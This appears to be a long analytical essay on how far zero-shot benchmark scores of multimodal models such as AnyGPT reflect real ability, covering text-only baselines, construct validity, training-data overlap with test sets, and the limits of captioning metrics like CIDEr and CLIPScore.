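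Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about images, each with four options. The wording gives away the answer to 300 of them, and the model gets all 300 right. Of the other 700, it perceives the answer to 40%, which is 280 questions. It guesses on the remaining 420 and gets a quarter of them right, which is 105. Its score is

(300 + 280 + 105) / 1,000 = 68.5%

A model that perceives nothing would also get the 300 right, and it would guess 175 of the other 700 correctly, for a score of 47.5%. The first model saw what it needed in 28% of the pictures, though its score of 68.5% alone might suggest about two thirds.

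A text-only baseline shows some of this. Without the images, the first model scores 47.5%, so its text-prior rate, the score without images divided by the score with them, is 47.5/68.5, or 69%. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, defined the rate this way for audio models and found averages between 60% and 72% on three audio benchmarks. The 69% rate overstates how much of the model's success comes from the text, because 175 of its 475 right answers without images are lucky guesses. Only 300 of the 685 right answers in the full test, or 44%, came from the wording. The rate would be fairly high even if the wording gave nothing away. A model that got 40% of the answers from the images and guessed the rest would score 55% with the images and 25% without them, a rate of 45%.

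The correction for chance from the first section turns 68.5% into 0.58 and 47.5% into 0.30, the shares of questions that the model answered without guessing. The difference, 0.28, is the share it answered through perception. The raw gap of 21 points is smaller because the model would have guessed 70 of those 280 answers correctly anyway. The correction is exact only because the example treats every question as either fully given away or a blind guess. In real tests the wording often rules out one or two options, so guesses succeed more than a quarter of the time.

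Foo and colleagues also sorted individual questions by asking each one with and without the recording. They call a question text-solvable if the model is right both times, audio-needed if it is right only with the recording, and audio-harmful if it is right only without it. Lucky guesses cause errors in this sorting too. In the image example, if the model's guesses in the two runs are unrelated, about 396 questions would be labeled text-solvable, although only 300 can be answered from the wording alone. Another 79 or so would be labeled as harmed by the image, although no image misleads the model.

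Memory is harder to separate from perception. A model that has memorised a question with its answer will still answer correctly without the picture, so the baseline shows that it did not need the picture. But if the model recognises the picture and recalls what people wrote about it, removing the picture also removes the cue for that memory, and the model's success looks like perception.

### Baselines that leave out part of the input

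Language researchers ran into this problem before multimodal models were common. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The task should require both texts. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) adapted an existing inference network to read only the hypothesis, then trained and tested it on ten datasets.

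On SNLI, the largest of the ten datasets, this network was right 69.0% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have given 34.3%, and the best system that read both texts got 89.3%. The network did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten. On SPR, one of those six, it got 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

The way people had written SNLI probably explains much of its weakness. Workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence for each of the three labels, and they seem to have favoured certain words for certain labels. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word points to a label:

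p(label | word) = hypotheses with that word and that label / hypotheses with that word

If a word appears in 200 hypotheses and 180 of them have the label "false", the value is 0.9, and a system can usually predict the label from the word without using the premise. Researchers still train baselines that ignore the premise. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one with ELECTRA, a more recent text network.

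Visual question answering, in which a system answers written questions about pictures, had the same problem. *Yin and Yang* (2015) describes a baseline that ignores the picture and gives the most common training answer for the question's first few words, up to four. This can work well because the answers in VQA, the first large dataset, were lopsided. According to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. The question writers could see the pictures, so they asked about things that were in them, such as a clock tower.

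*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced VQA v2, a repaired dataset that pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both, so it can be right about at most one. Every model the researchers tested did significantly worse on the repaired dataset, and they concluded that the models had learned to exploit the wording of the questions. AnyMAL's strictly zero-shot score of 64.2% comes from VQA v2, which makes it better evidence that the model uses the pictures than the same score on the original dataset would be.

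Most of these baselines relied on regularities they had learned from the dataset's own training examples. Defenders of the broad reading point out that zero-shot testing removes this advantage, but a model with general knowledge can still answer some questions from the text alone. Foo and colleagues give the example of a question from MMAU, an audio benchmark, that asks for the source of a "moo" sound. Large language models have much more general knowledge than the networks of 2018, so they can answer more questions this way.

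How much this matters depends on the form of the test. A transcription test has no question that could hint at the answer, and a model is very unlikely to transcribe a sentence by luck. AnyGPT's tests required the model to describe, transcribe or generate something, so the argument has less force against its scores than against those in newer reports, which rely more on questions with short, checkable answers. The Qwen team still reports scores on MMAU, one of the three benchmarks that Foo and colleagues examined.

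### Whether a list of scores measures a general ability

Even a score that reflected only perception would describe just one task. Developers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that a model understands images. Social scientists call an ability like this a construct, meaning something that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests of constructs such as personality. It is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after.

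Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers wrongly treated success on ImageNet and on GLUE, a set of tests of English, as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. They compare these finite and rather arbitrary selections of data to the museum in the Sesame Street picture book that inspired their title. The museum supposedly contains everything in the world, but its rooms have arbitrary themes, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. In their view, a larger selection would not solve the problem, because any dataset comes from particular people, places and purposes.

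Raji and colleagues argue that shared tests worked well for their original purpose. In the 1980s, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, researchers began to compare speech recognition and machine translation systems on common data. These were practical jobs, so a test only had to resemble the job. Later researchers used the same format to test abilities not tied to a specific job. Raji and colleagues argue that anyone setting out to measure a general ability would have chosen tasks based on a theory of that ability, but the later researchers mostly gathered what was easily available.

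AnyGPT's tests are fairly narrow. Zhan and colleagues used one established dataset for each direction of conversion between text and another modality, and all the speech in those datasets came from people reading aloud. Good results on these tests are weak evidence of how well the model would handle a noisy conversation, and adding more recordings of the same kind would not change that.

Raji and colleagues accepted that benchmarks are useful but objected to the claims of generality. They also allowed that testing whether knowledge from one language task helps with another could, in principle, measure a specific and perhaps well-defined kind of generality. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) goes further, arguing that capability benchmarks cannot characterise broader capabilities even when researchers combine them.

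*Measuring what Matters* (2025) tries to make the complaint testable by dividing construct validity into several parts. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. Convergent validity is whether the results agree with those of tests for similar abilities, and discriminant validity is whether they do not follow the results of tests for different abilities.

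*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats agreement and separation between tests as a statistical question. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The simplest model of this kind can be written as

score of a model on a test = weight of the test × ability of the model + error

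where the weight is larger for tests that depend more on the ability. If the equation holds, one unseen ability explains why the scores rise and fall together, and the error term covers whatever is peculiar to each test.

The same reasoning applies to audio. If speech test scores reflect an ability to listen, they should correlate more closely with scores on tests of music and everyday sounds than with scores on a written exam. If the written exam predicts the audio scores just as well, the audio test may largely measure the language model. Questions that a model can answer from their wording make this more likely, because they bring language ability into the score.

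### General-Level and the search for synergy

Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Path to Multimodal Generalist* that good scores on many tasks are not enough. Their ranking system, General-Level, gives credit for what they call synergy, meaning that knowledge from one task or modality improves the model's performance on another. A model that held many unrelated skills in one network could have excellent scores and no synergy. *Generalist Multimodal AI* describes the ultimate goal of multimodal learning differently, as a single model that performs, or easily adapts to, diverse multimodal tasks. By that standard, good scores on many tasks are themselves the achievement.

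Measuring synergy directly would require comparing a model trained on tasks A and B with otherwise identical models trained on only one of them. General-Level's project page, *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM*, explains that this is impractical because a finished model has usually learned both tasks already and would have to be retrained without one of them. The researchers instead count it as evidence of synergy when a general model beats the best specialist on a task.

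*Beyond Evaluation*, a set of conference slides (Fei, 2025), describes the five levels and the tests behind them, called General-Bench. General-Bench has 702 tasks and 325,876 items in images, video, audio, 3D and language. The slides do not list in readable form which models reached which level, but Okonkwo's *GPT-4V Only Reaches Level-2?* gives examples from an evaluation dated December 2024.

| Level | What a model must do | Examples |
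|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead on a single task, as a specialist | – |
| 2 | Handle many tasks, without evidence of synergy | Unified-IO-2-XXL, AnyGPT, NExT-GPT-V1.5 |
| 3 | Beat specialists on some tasks | Qwen2-VL-72B, LLaVA-One-Vision-72B, Sa2VA-26B |
| 4 | Beat specialists at both understanding and generating | Mini-Gemini, Vitron-V1, Emu2-37B |
| 5 | Also beat the best language systems on language tasks | none |

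The score for Level 4 is the harmonic mean of a model's results for understanding and generation, which is lower than the ordinary average when the two results differ. Results of 20 and 5, for example, have an ordinary average of 12.5 but a harmonic mean of 8. If either result is zero, the score is zero.

AnyGPT was among the top three models at Level 2, which fits the broad but uneven results in the previous section. Okonkwo's article is a secondary source, and it inconsistently lists GPT-4V under both Level 2 and Level 3. The placements are also two years old and predate the recent Qwen models.

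Fei reports that few general models beat the specialists and that most were better at understanding than at generating. Synergy was strongest between images and video. Knowledge of language helped with the other modalities, but no other modality significantly improved performance on language, and no model reached Level 5. In the Qwen team's more recent comparison of its omni model with its text-and-image model, the extra modalities brought no clear gain on science and programming questions, which is compatible with Fei's finding about language.

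Using wins over specialists as a substitute for synergy may overstate or understate it. A general model may beat a specialist only because it is larger or learned from more data. It may also transfer a lot of knowledge between tasks and still lose, because the specialist has trained on the task's own examples. Fei concedes that the comparison is unfair but calls it necessary. A general model can also drop a level without changing if somebody builds a better specialist.

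General-Level is calculated from single scores, so it also has their problem. A model with a strong language component might beat an image specialist by answering from the wording of the questions, and this would count as synergy in the ranking. General-Bench accepts free-form answers, which reduces the effect of lucky guesses but not of clues in the questions. The results are therefore better evidence that breadth and excellence are different than of how much knowledge models transfer.

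### Replies from defenders of the scores

Defenders of zero-shot scores can reply that the need for an inference is not enough to discredit a test, because every test requires one. An examiner who sets thirty chemistry questions also draws a conclusion about questions that were not in the exam. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) accepts that evaluation is inference and recommends stating assumptions about capability explicitly. In the worked example, the step from 68.5% and 47.5% to a perception rate of 28% depends on an assumption about how the model guesses, and anyone who knows the assumption can challenge it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) likewise offers its evaluation method as a way to analyse construct validity.

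Some clues in the text are legitimate. Poliak and colleagues accepted that background knowledge may be a proper part of understanding language, and objected mainly to accidental patterns in the data. A person who mishears a word on the telephone works it out from the rest of the sentence, and it would be odd to refuse a speech recogniser credit for doing the same. But people mostly ask a machine about a picture when they cannot tell the answer without seeing the picture, so for that use, questions that can be answered from the text alone are the least informative part of a test.

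Some developers also add controls. *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical audio, tested three models without the recordings. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.5% to 38.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 42.8% to 30.8%. The paper concludes that the audio contributes materially in every case. This is convincing for Gemini and less so for Audio Flamingo 3, which fell only from 24.1% to 21.0%. In *Don't CLAP*, the same control showed that the recording made little difference to Qwen2-Audio, which chose the right music caption 68.1% of the time with it and 64.4% without it.

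AnyGPT's music captioning test has no control that scores captions paired with the wrong recordings, though Zhan and colleagues could have added one with little effort. Controls do less to answer the objection of Raji and colleagues, because a model can make full use of every recording in a test and still fail on kinds of recording that the test leaves out. To answer that objection, developers would have to say beforehand which ability they mean, which other tests should give similar results, and what pattern of scores would count against their claim.

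## Whether the test material was unseen in training

The argument for trusting zero-shot scores over tuned ones holds only if the model had no chance to learn the test material beforehand. Developers mean different things when they call that material unseen.

Test material can be unseen in three senses, which LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection used to test AnyGPT's transcription, illustrates. Its test items are unseen if the training data contained none of the test recordings or their transcripts, which rules out memorised answers. Its training split is unseen if the model also did not train on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of training recordings, which rules out habits peculiar to the dataset, such as its transcription style. The kind of data is unseen only if the model did not train on similar recordings from elsewhere, such as other volunteers reading other old books aloud. A model can easily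 meet the first two conditions while having trained on thousands of hours of the same kind of audio.

Zhan and colleagues said that AnyGPT had not trained on "downstream training samples", which covers only the training splits. Their conclusion that the model had to generalise to an unknown test distribution also requires that it had not trained on the same kind of data as the test material.

### AnyGPT's training data

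Unlike many developers, Zhan and colleagues published a list of their pretraining data, so outsiders can check whether it contained the test material. The image data included about 300 million image-text pairs filtered from two web collections, LAION-2B and LAION-COCO. The 57,000 hours of English speech came from GigaSpeech (audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube), Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) and Multilingual LibriSpeech, or MLS (audiobooks). The music came from more than a million online videos. The table compares this material with the tests.

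| Test data | Overlap with training that is documented | Overlap that is only possible |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | Training captions in COCO's style, written by a model that had itself trained on COCO | COCO photographs among the web images or in the image tokenizer's training data |
| LibriSpeech | Speech tokenizer trained on LibriSpeech; 44,000 hours of audiobooks from the same source | Test sentences in LLaMA-2's training text; test readers' voices in the training audio |
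| VCTK | None; no speakers in common | – |
| MusicCaps | Music from the same website, YouTube | The same clips |

COCO influenced AnyGPT's image data through another model, BLIP. LAION-COCO consists of 600 million web images that BLIP recaptioned, and *Large Multilingual Models Pivot Zero-Shot Multimodal Learning across Languages* (2023) describes the new captions as "mimicking the MS COCO style". BLIP's developers used one component to write captions for web images and another to filter out bad captions. They had fine-tuned both components on COCO, according to *The Role of Data Curation in Image Captioning* (2023), which avoided the problem in its own COCO experiments by using a version of BLIP pretrained without this captioning and filtering. *BLIP* (2022) labels its COCO captioning scores as fine-tuned and takes its zero-shot captioning scores from a different dataset, NoCaps.

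The final stage of AnyGPT's pretraining probably strengthened the effect. After the main run, Zhan and colleagues trained the model for another 4,000 steps on cleaner data, using LAION-COCO for image captioning.

CIDEr rewards overlap with the wording of COCO's human captions, so a model's style affects its score. Moon and colleagues found that the larger AnyMAL scored slightly below the smaller one on COCO, and they attributed this to the wordiness of its language model, since COCO captions are short. They had trained AnyMAL's image adapter on pairs from LAION-2B, whose texts come from web pages. AnyGPT outscored both versions, but it differs from AnyMAL in many other ways, so caption style may explain only part of the gap, or none of it. Still, a model that has learned to write like a COCO annotator has an advantage on CIDEr that is unrelated to how well it recognises what is in a picture.

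The 5,000 test photographs could themselves be in the training data, because COCO's photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and LAION's came from a crawl of the public web. The evidence above does not show that they are, and Zhan and colleagues do not report checking.

Test material could also have reached AnyGPT through its image tokenizer, which comes from *Planting a SEED of Vision in Large Language Model* (2023). Zhan and colleagues name the training data of their speech and music tokenizers but not of this one. According to *Making LLaMA SEE and Draw with SEED Tokenizer* (2023), the SEED team trained its own language model, SEED-LLaMA, on about half a million COCO caption pairs as well as on LAION-COCO. SEED-LLaMA, which has the highest caption score in AnyGPT's comparison, was therefore trained on COCO's own captions, while AnyGPT was trained on imitations of them.

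For speech, the promise of unseen test material fails if it covers the whole system, because the tokenizer that turns each LibriSpeech test recording into codes was trained on LibriSpeech and Common Voice. The promise may hold for the language model, whose listed training data does not include LibriSpeech. The practical effect is probably small, since a speech tokenizer learns to compress and rebuild sound, not to transcribe it, and AnyGPT made three times as many errors as the specialist models. Still, a tokenizer trained on LibriSpeech should represent LibriSpeech's test recordings better than telephone calls.

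MLS matters more because it is so similar to the test. Pratap, Xu and colleagues (2020) wrote in *MLS* that they built it from LibriVox, the volunteer audiobook project that also supplied LibriSpeech, and made the English part "exclusive to the previous LibriSpeech dataset". The two training sets share speakers and books, but by their account the development and test sets are completely independent. They allowed one book to appear in several portions, since different volunteers may read different chapters. So AnyGPT may have trained on other chapters of the books in the LibriSpeech test, though probably not on the test recordings.

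Pratap and colleagues also compared the two collections by training the same recogniser once on LibriSpeech's 960 hours and once on the 44,500 English hours of MLS, then testing both versions on LibriSpeech. Without a language model, the LibriSpeech version had a word error rate of 2.8% on the clean test portion, against 3.09% for the MLS version. On the harder portion the MLS version did better, at 5.50% against 7.1%. MLS is about 46 times larger, so it may be less useful per hour of training for this test. But Pratap and colleagues called the two training sets "interchangeable and complementary", and AnyGPT's protocol excluded LibriSpeech while using 44,000 hours of MLS. AnyGPT probably had not seen the test recordings in training, but it had clearly trained on the same kind of data.

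Readers may appear in both the training and test data even when a dataset was designed to keep them separate. Pratap and colleagues intended no speaker to appear in more than one portion of MLS, but *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) reports that some readers appear across the official portions. Of its 1,726,583 training samples, 60,825 (3.5%) share a speaker with the development or test data. This overlap involves MLS's own test sets, not LibriSpeech's, but it suggests that developers should check for shared readers even when a dataset's documentation says there are none. GigaSpeech would need the same check because some of it is audiobooks.

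The only overlap check that Zhan and colleagues report is the one for speakers in the VCTK speech synthesis test.

MusicCaps takes its clips from AudioSet, Google's collection of labelled excerpts from YouTube videos, and AnyGPT's music data also came largely from YouTube, so some clips may well be in both. Zhan and colleagues trained on captions that GPT-4 wrote from each video's title, description, keywords and other metadata, not on the MusicCaps captions, so an overlapping clip would have had a different description. AnyGPT's weak music scores don't suggest memorisation either. Overlap would be easy to check, since AudioSet identifies each clip by its YouTube video and a program could compare those videos with the ones in AnyGPT's training data.

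### Test sentences in the training of language models

AnyGPT's language model, LLaMA-2, had trained on about two trillion tokens of text before it received any speech. LibriSpeech's transcripts are sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books, and many of the sentences that Common Voice volunteers read aloud come from Wikipedia. Developers often train language models on text from both sites.

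Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, measured how much text from two speech datasets, LibriSpeech and Common Voice, appears in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They identified the 210 books behind LibriSpeech's development and test sets and searched the Pile for near copies of each. The books they found contain 6,873 of the 11,126 development and test sentences, or 62%. For Common Voice, they found 10,388 of 32,796 English sentences, or 32%, word for word in Wikipedia articles that the Pile includes. They think the true figure may be higher, because their search missed sentences with slightly different wording.

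Whether this includes AnyGPT is unknown. Meta trained the first LLaMA on Project Gutenberg, with each book appearing about twice on average, but has not disclosed what it trained LLaMA-2 on.

To measure the effect, Tseng and colleagues first tried existing language models that had trained on the Pile. The leaked sentences were slightly more predictable to these models than the others were. But the same was true for simple word-sequence models that had trained on neither group, so the leaked sentences may just be easier. They then trained pairs of their own models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Both models in a pair trained for the same number of steps on text from the Pile, but for one of them they mixed in 82 of the LibriSpeech books that the Pile lacks.

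They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log probabilities of all tokens) / number of words)

A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of 100, and lower values mean more predictable text. In one pair, adding the books reduced the perplexity of the leaked sentences from 126.34 to 123.84. The effect was largest in the largest model and did not shrink as the total amount of training text grew. When the books were included twice, perplexity fell by 4.7. As a control, adding 82 books from LibriSpeech's training portion instead lowered the perplexity of the same sentences by only 0.6, so exposure to similar books explains little of the effect.

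Next they built speech recognisers. Each had a speech encoder and one of the 6.9-billion-parameter language models, both frozen, and a small connecting network that trained on LibriSpeech. These are the word error rates, averaged over five runs:

| LibriSpeech portion | Leaked sentences: without the books | Leaked sentences: with the books | Other sentences: without the books | Other sentences: with the books |
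|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, clean | 3.59% | 3.77% | 3.28% | 2.77% |
| Development, harder | 6.51% | 5.93% | 7.39% | 7.01% |
| Test, clean | 3.94% | 3.50% | 3.96% | 3.61% |
| Test, harder | 6.85% | 6.97% | 6.88% | 6.89% |

If memorised text were helping, the leaked sentences should have improved more than the others, but averaged over the four portions, they improved by 0.18 points and the others by 0.31. The recognisers with contaminated language models still assigned higher probabilities to the leaked sentences. The increase was statistically significant but small. In the version that also produced punctuation, perplexity on leaked sentences from the clean test portion fell from 1.611 to 1.604.

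Tseng and colleagues suggest that the shift was too small to change which candidate transcript ranked first. For example, if the audio already makes "kettle" far more probable than "settle", slightly raising the probability of "kettle" does not change the transcript. They still recommend evaluating such systems on held-out data, because this kind of bias could matter more in speech translation or dialogue.

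Leaked text is therefore a minor worry for AnyGPT's 8.5% on LibriSpeech. Transcription is probably the task where leakage matters least, because the recording determines nearly every word. Leakage is a bigger worry for multiple-choice questions published online next to their answers, and the newer model reports rely much more on questions. The experiment also used fairly small models and short training runs, and larger models memorise more.

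### How often a concept appears in the training data

Even if the training data contained none of a test's pictures, it usually contained other pictures of the same things. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how much test scores depend on these other pictures. They listed 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurred in five collections of image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if a word search found the concept in the caption and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

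Across architectures, tasks and collections, performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of pairs showing the concept)

If a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 pairs and 50% after 10,000, it would need about 100,000 pairs to reach 60% and about a million to reach 70%. Steady gains in accuracy thus require exponentially more data. Whisper's error rates in different languages followed a similar pattern.

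A collection with many pictures of dogs probably has some that closely resemble the dogs in the test. Udandarao and colleagues checked the effect of such near copies by removing the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and evaluating models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, so close resemblance had been contributing to the scores, but the logarithmic trend remained. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts.

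They then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, with 130,000 newly downloaded pictures. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored much lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the gap was narrower for larger models.

Frequency may not be the only cause, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like several other small brown snakes, which would lower accuracy on "Let It Wag!" even for a model trained on plenty of examples. The synthetic experiment is evidence that difficulty isn't the full explanation, because the trend followed the frequencies in a collection with a different mix of concepts. The frequency counts also depend on an automatic tagger, which makes mistakes.

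Defenders of zero-shot scores can accept most of this, because the CLIP researchers used the term for unseen datasets and never claimed that CLIP could name things absent from its training data. A person also cannot name a wormsnake without having learned the word. But the finding changes what a score means. A high average on a test of common objects shows that the training data covered those objects well, but it may be a poor guide to performance on rarer ones. *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* (2021) introduced the object-finding model GLIP and compared versions trained on different data. The version trained on curated public caption sets did slightly better on COCO, a test of common objects, while the version trained on newly crawled web data did better on LVIS, which has more than 1,000 categories. The researchers guessed that the public sets contained more common categories and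 fewer rare ones.

### How developers label seen and unseen data

Some developers disclose which scores come from data the model had trained on. Moon and colleagues put a dagger on the AnyMAL score that was not strictly zero-shot, and on rival models' scores with the same problem. They left rival models that had trained on COCO out of their table of COCO captioning results.

They were less strict with sound. They trained their audio adapter on 46,000 samples from AudioCaps, a dataset of described sounds, then reported a CIDEr of 77.8 on AudioCaps under the heading "zeroshot". Even if the test clips were new to the model, it had trained on the same dataset, so by the standard they applied to pictures this score would need a dagger. Readers can find this out only because the paper lists the training data.

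Shukor and colleagues handled the problem more simply for UnIVAL. They trained the model only on the training portions of public datasets. Then, without fine-tuning, they reported results separately for "seen datasets" and "unseen datasets", using the term "zero-shot" only for the unseen ones. For the unseen datasets, they printed a rival model's score in grey if that model had trained on the dataset.

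The grey scores show that training on a dataset helps more in some cases than in others. Unified-IO, an earlier general model, had trained on both OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and VizWiz, whose questions come from blind people asking about their own photographs. On VizWiz it scored 45.8%, far above UnIVAL (20.2%) and Flamingo-3B (28.9%), neither of which had trained on it. On OKVQA it scored 37.8%, slightly below both. The manner of training also matters. UnIVAL's CIDEr score for COCO captions was 91.0 after pretraining on many datasets, including COCO, and 137.0 after fine-tuning on COCO alone.

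A dataset can also influence a zero-shot score without contributing any training examples. *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers* (2021) defines zero-shot as testing on a dataset other than the pretraining data, without fine-tuning. It reports zero-shot results on the test images of Flickr30k, a captioned photo collection, using a saved copy of the model chosen by its score on Flickr30k's validation images. *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* describes the same practice for GLIP, and explains that models may overfit as pretraining continues. Choosing among a few saved copies probably adds little to a score, but older zero-shot research objected to this kind of tuning on test classes. A developer can avoid it by choosing the copy on some other dataset.

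### Checks and tests that would settle the matter

Someone with AnyGPT's training data could remove much of the uncertainty without training anything. They could compare the video list with the MusicCaps clips, search the web images for copies of COCO's 5,000 test photographs, and match the audiobooks' readers and chapters against LibriSpeech's test set. If the searches found nothing, the test items would count as unseen. If they found overlap, scores could be reported with and without the affected items. A comparison model that had not trained on those items would also be needed, since Tseng and colleagues found that leaked sentences can be easier to begin with.

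To test the influence of caption style, the researchers could repeat AnyGPT's last 4,000 training steps with captions from a model that had never trained on COCO. A CIDEr that stayed near 107 would suggest that the COCO-style captions in those steps contributed little to the score, and a large drop would suggest that they contributed a lot. Repeating the main run would be a fuller test but would take much more compute. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues needed 15 days on eight GPUs to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the Pile.

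When a model's developers keep its training data secret, outsiders cannot search the data for test material, so the best evidence would come from new tests. Hessel and colleagues made a small test of this kind with 250 unpublished photographs. A new speech test would need new sentences as well as new voices, because a model may have seen the text of an old book even if the recording is new. A model might score lower on a new test either because it is harder or because it is less familiar, and human scores on both tests would help separate these explanations. If people do equally well on both but the model does much worse on the new one, the model has probably benefited from familiarity with the old one. If the new test is kept private, other researchers cannot inspect the questions, and the questions stop being private once someone sends them to a company's servers.

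A new test of the same kind would still not show whether a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of data. AnyGPT's speech recognition could be tested for this with existing recordings, such as the telephone calls and noisy conversations that Radford and colleagues used to test Whisper. Zhan and colleagues reported AnyGPT's error rate only for audiobooks.

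## Whether the scoring methods track quality

A model's score on new material is informative only if the scoring method ranks outputs as people would. This applies to AnyGPT's four main measures (CIDEr, CLIPScore, CLAP score and word error rate) and to questions with right answers, which look easier to mark but have their own problems.

### CIDEr and the wording of captions

CIDEr compares a caption with the captions people wrote, not with the picture. If a photograph shows a kite that none of the five annotators mentioned, a caption that mentions the kite scores lower than the same caption without it. A caption with "sofa" where the annotators wrote "couch" also loses credit.

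Researchers check a measure of this kind against human ratings with Kendall's rank correlation, which takes pairs of captions and asks whether the measure and the raters put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.44 means agreement on 72% of pairs and disagreement on 28%. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, report these correlations for five sets of ratings:

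| Ratings | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert (scores from 1 to 4) | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Flickr8k-CF (yes-or-no votes) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Composite (scores from 1 to 5) | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Polaris (131,000 judgments, including captions from ten models) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Nebula (an extension of Polaris) | 0.48 | 0.47 |

CIDEr has the highest correlation of the five older word-matching measures on three of these sets. CLIPScore, which uses the picture, does clearly better on the first three sets, but the two measures are level on Polaris and Nebula, which are closest to AnyGPT's test because they contain many machine-written captions. CIDEr is also fairly good at detecting a wrong word. When researchers changed one word of a COCO caption to make it false, CIDEr scored the original higher 85.7% of the time, ten percentage points more than the next-best word-matching measure.

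CIDEr does much worse at comparing people with machines. Sarto and colleagues randomly picked one of the five human captions for each COCO test image and scored it against the other four. The human captions got a CIDEr of 87.6. Show and Tell, a captioning model from 2015, got 97.2, and BLIP-2, a 2023 model tuned on COCO, got 146.0. AnyGPT's 107.5 is also well above the human score.

CIDEr can score a less informative caption above every human one. Suppose five people describe a photograph, and each uses one word that all five share and one that nobody else uses. If all words carry equal weight, the similarity between any two of their captions is 0.5, but a caption with only the shared word has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them. A model trained on many captions learns the shared words. CIDEr is designed to measure consensus, and it does so here, but the most typical caption is not necessarily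 the best one.

In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) had people score COCO captions mainly on correctness and coverage of what mattered in the picture. Raters scored human captions substantially higher than machine captions, especially on coverage, while most automatic measures, including CIDEr, ranked the machine captions higher. CLIPScore agreed with the raters better than the word-matching measures did because it responded more to coverage. The best captioning models have improved since 2021, so the human advantage may be smaller now.

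CIDEr also depends heavily on caption length. When Sarto and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe images briefly, its captions averaged 14.5 words and scored 69.6. With the model's default prompt, they averaged 49.5 words and scored 0.3. InstructBLIP's score fell from 142.2 to 2.8. CIDEr-D's length penalty accounts for most of this, since it divides the score of a caption 39 words longer than the human one by more than a billion. CLIPScore rose slightly for both models.

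In the AnyGPT table, InstructBLIP has a CIDEr of 102.2, which is 40 points below the figure Sarto and colleagues obtained with a short prompt. The two evaluations may have used different prompts or versions of the model. But the difference is much larger than AnyGPT's five-point lead over InstructBLIP, so that lead is weak evidence that AnyGPT describes pictures better.

CIDEr works best for comparing systems that write in the same style and at the same length, but even there developers can make it unreliable by training models to raise it. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that captioning models tuned to raise their CIDEr often write less informative captions, and that models tuned to raise their CLIPScore write long and repetitive ones.

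To check whether AnyGPT's CIDEr score of 107.5 reflects the quality of its captions, researchers could ask AnyGPT and competing models for captions of about ten words, mix in human captions, and have people rate them all without knowing who or what wrote each one. If the raters rank the models in the same order as CIDEr does, CIDEr is good enough for comparing them, even though it would still rank the human captions too low.

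### What the 0.67 for GILL measures

In image generation, AnyGPT scored 0.65, against 0.67 for GILL, 0.66 for Emu and 0.69 for SEED-LLaMA. Zhan and colleagues call the measure CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues defined as a comparison between an image and a caption. But the scores for the other three models come from comparing one image with another.

Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov (2023) introduced GILL in *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models*, connecting a frozen language model to an existing image generator. Their "CLIP similarity" is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the generated picture and the real photograph that the text describes. They tested GILL on illustrated stories and on conversations about pictures, where it scored at most 0.645, so the 0.67 must come from somewhere else.

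*Making LLaMA SEE and Draw with SEED Tokenizer* reports CLIP similarity scores on COCO of 67.45 for GILL, 66.46 for Emu and 69.07 for SEED-LLaMA, computed "following GILL". The three numbers in AnyGPT's table are these scores divided by 100 and rounded.

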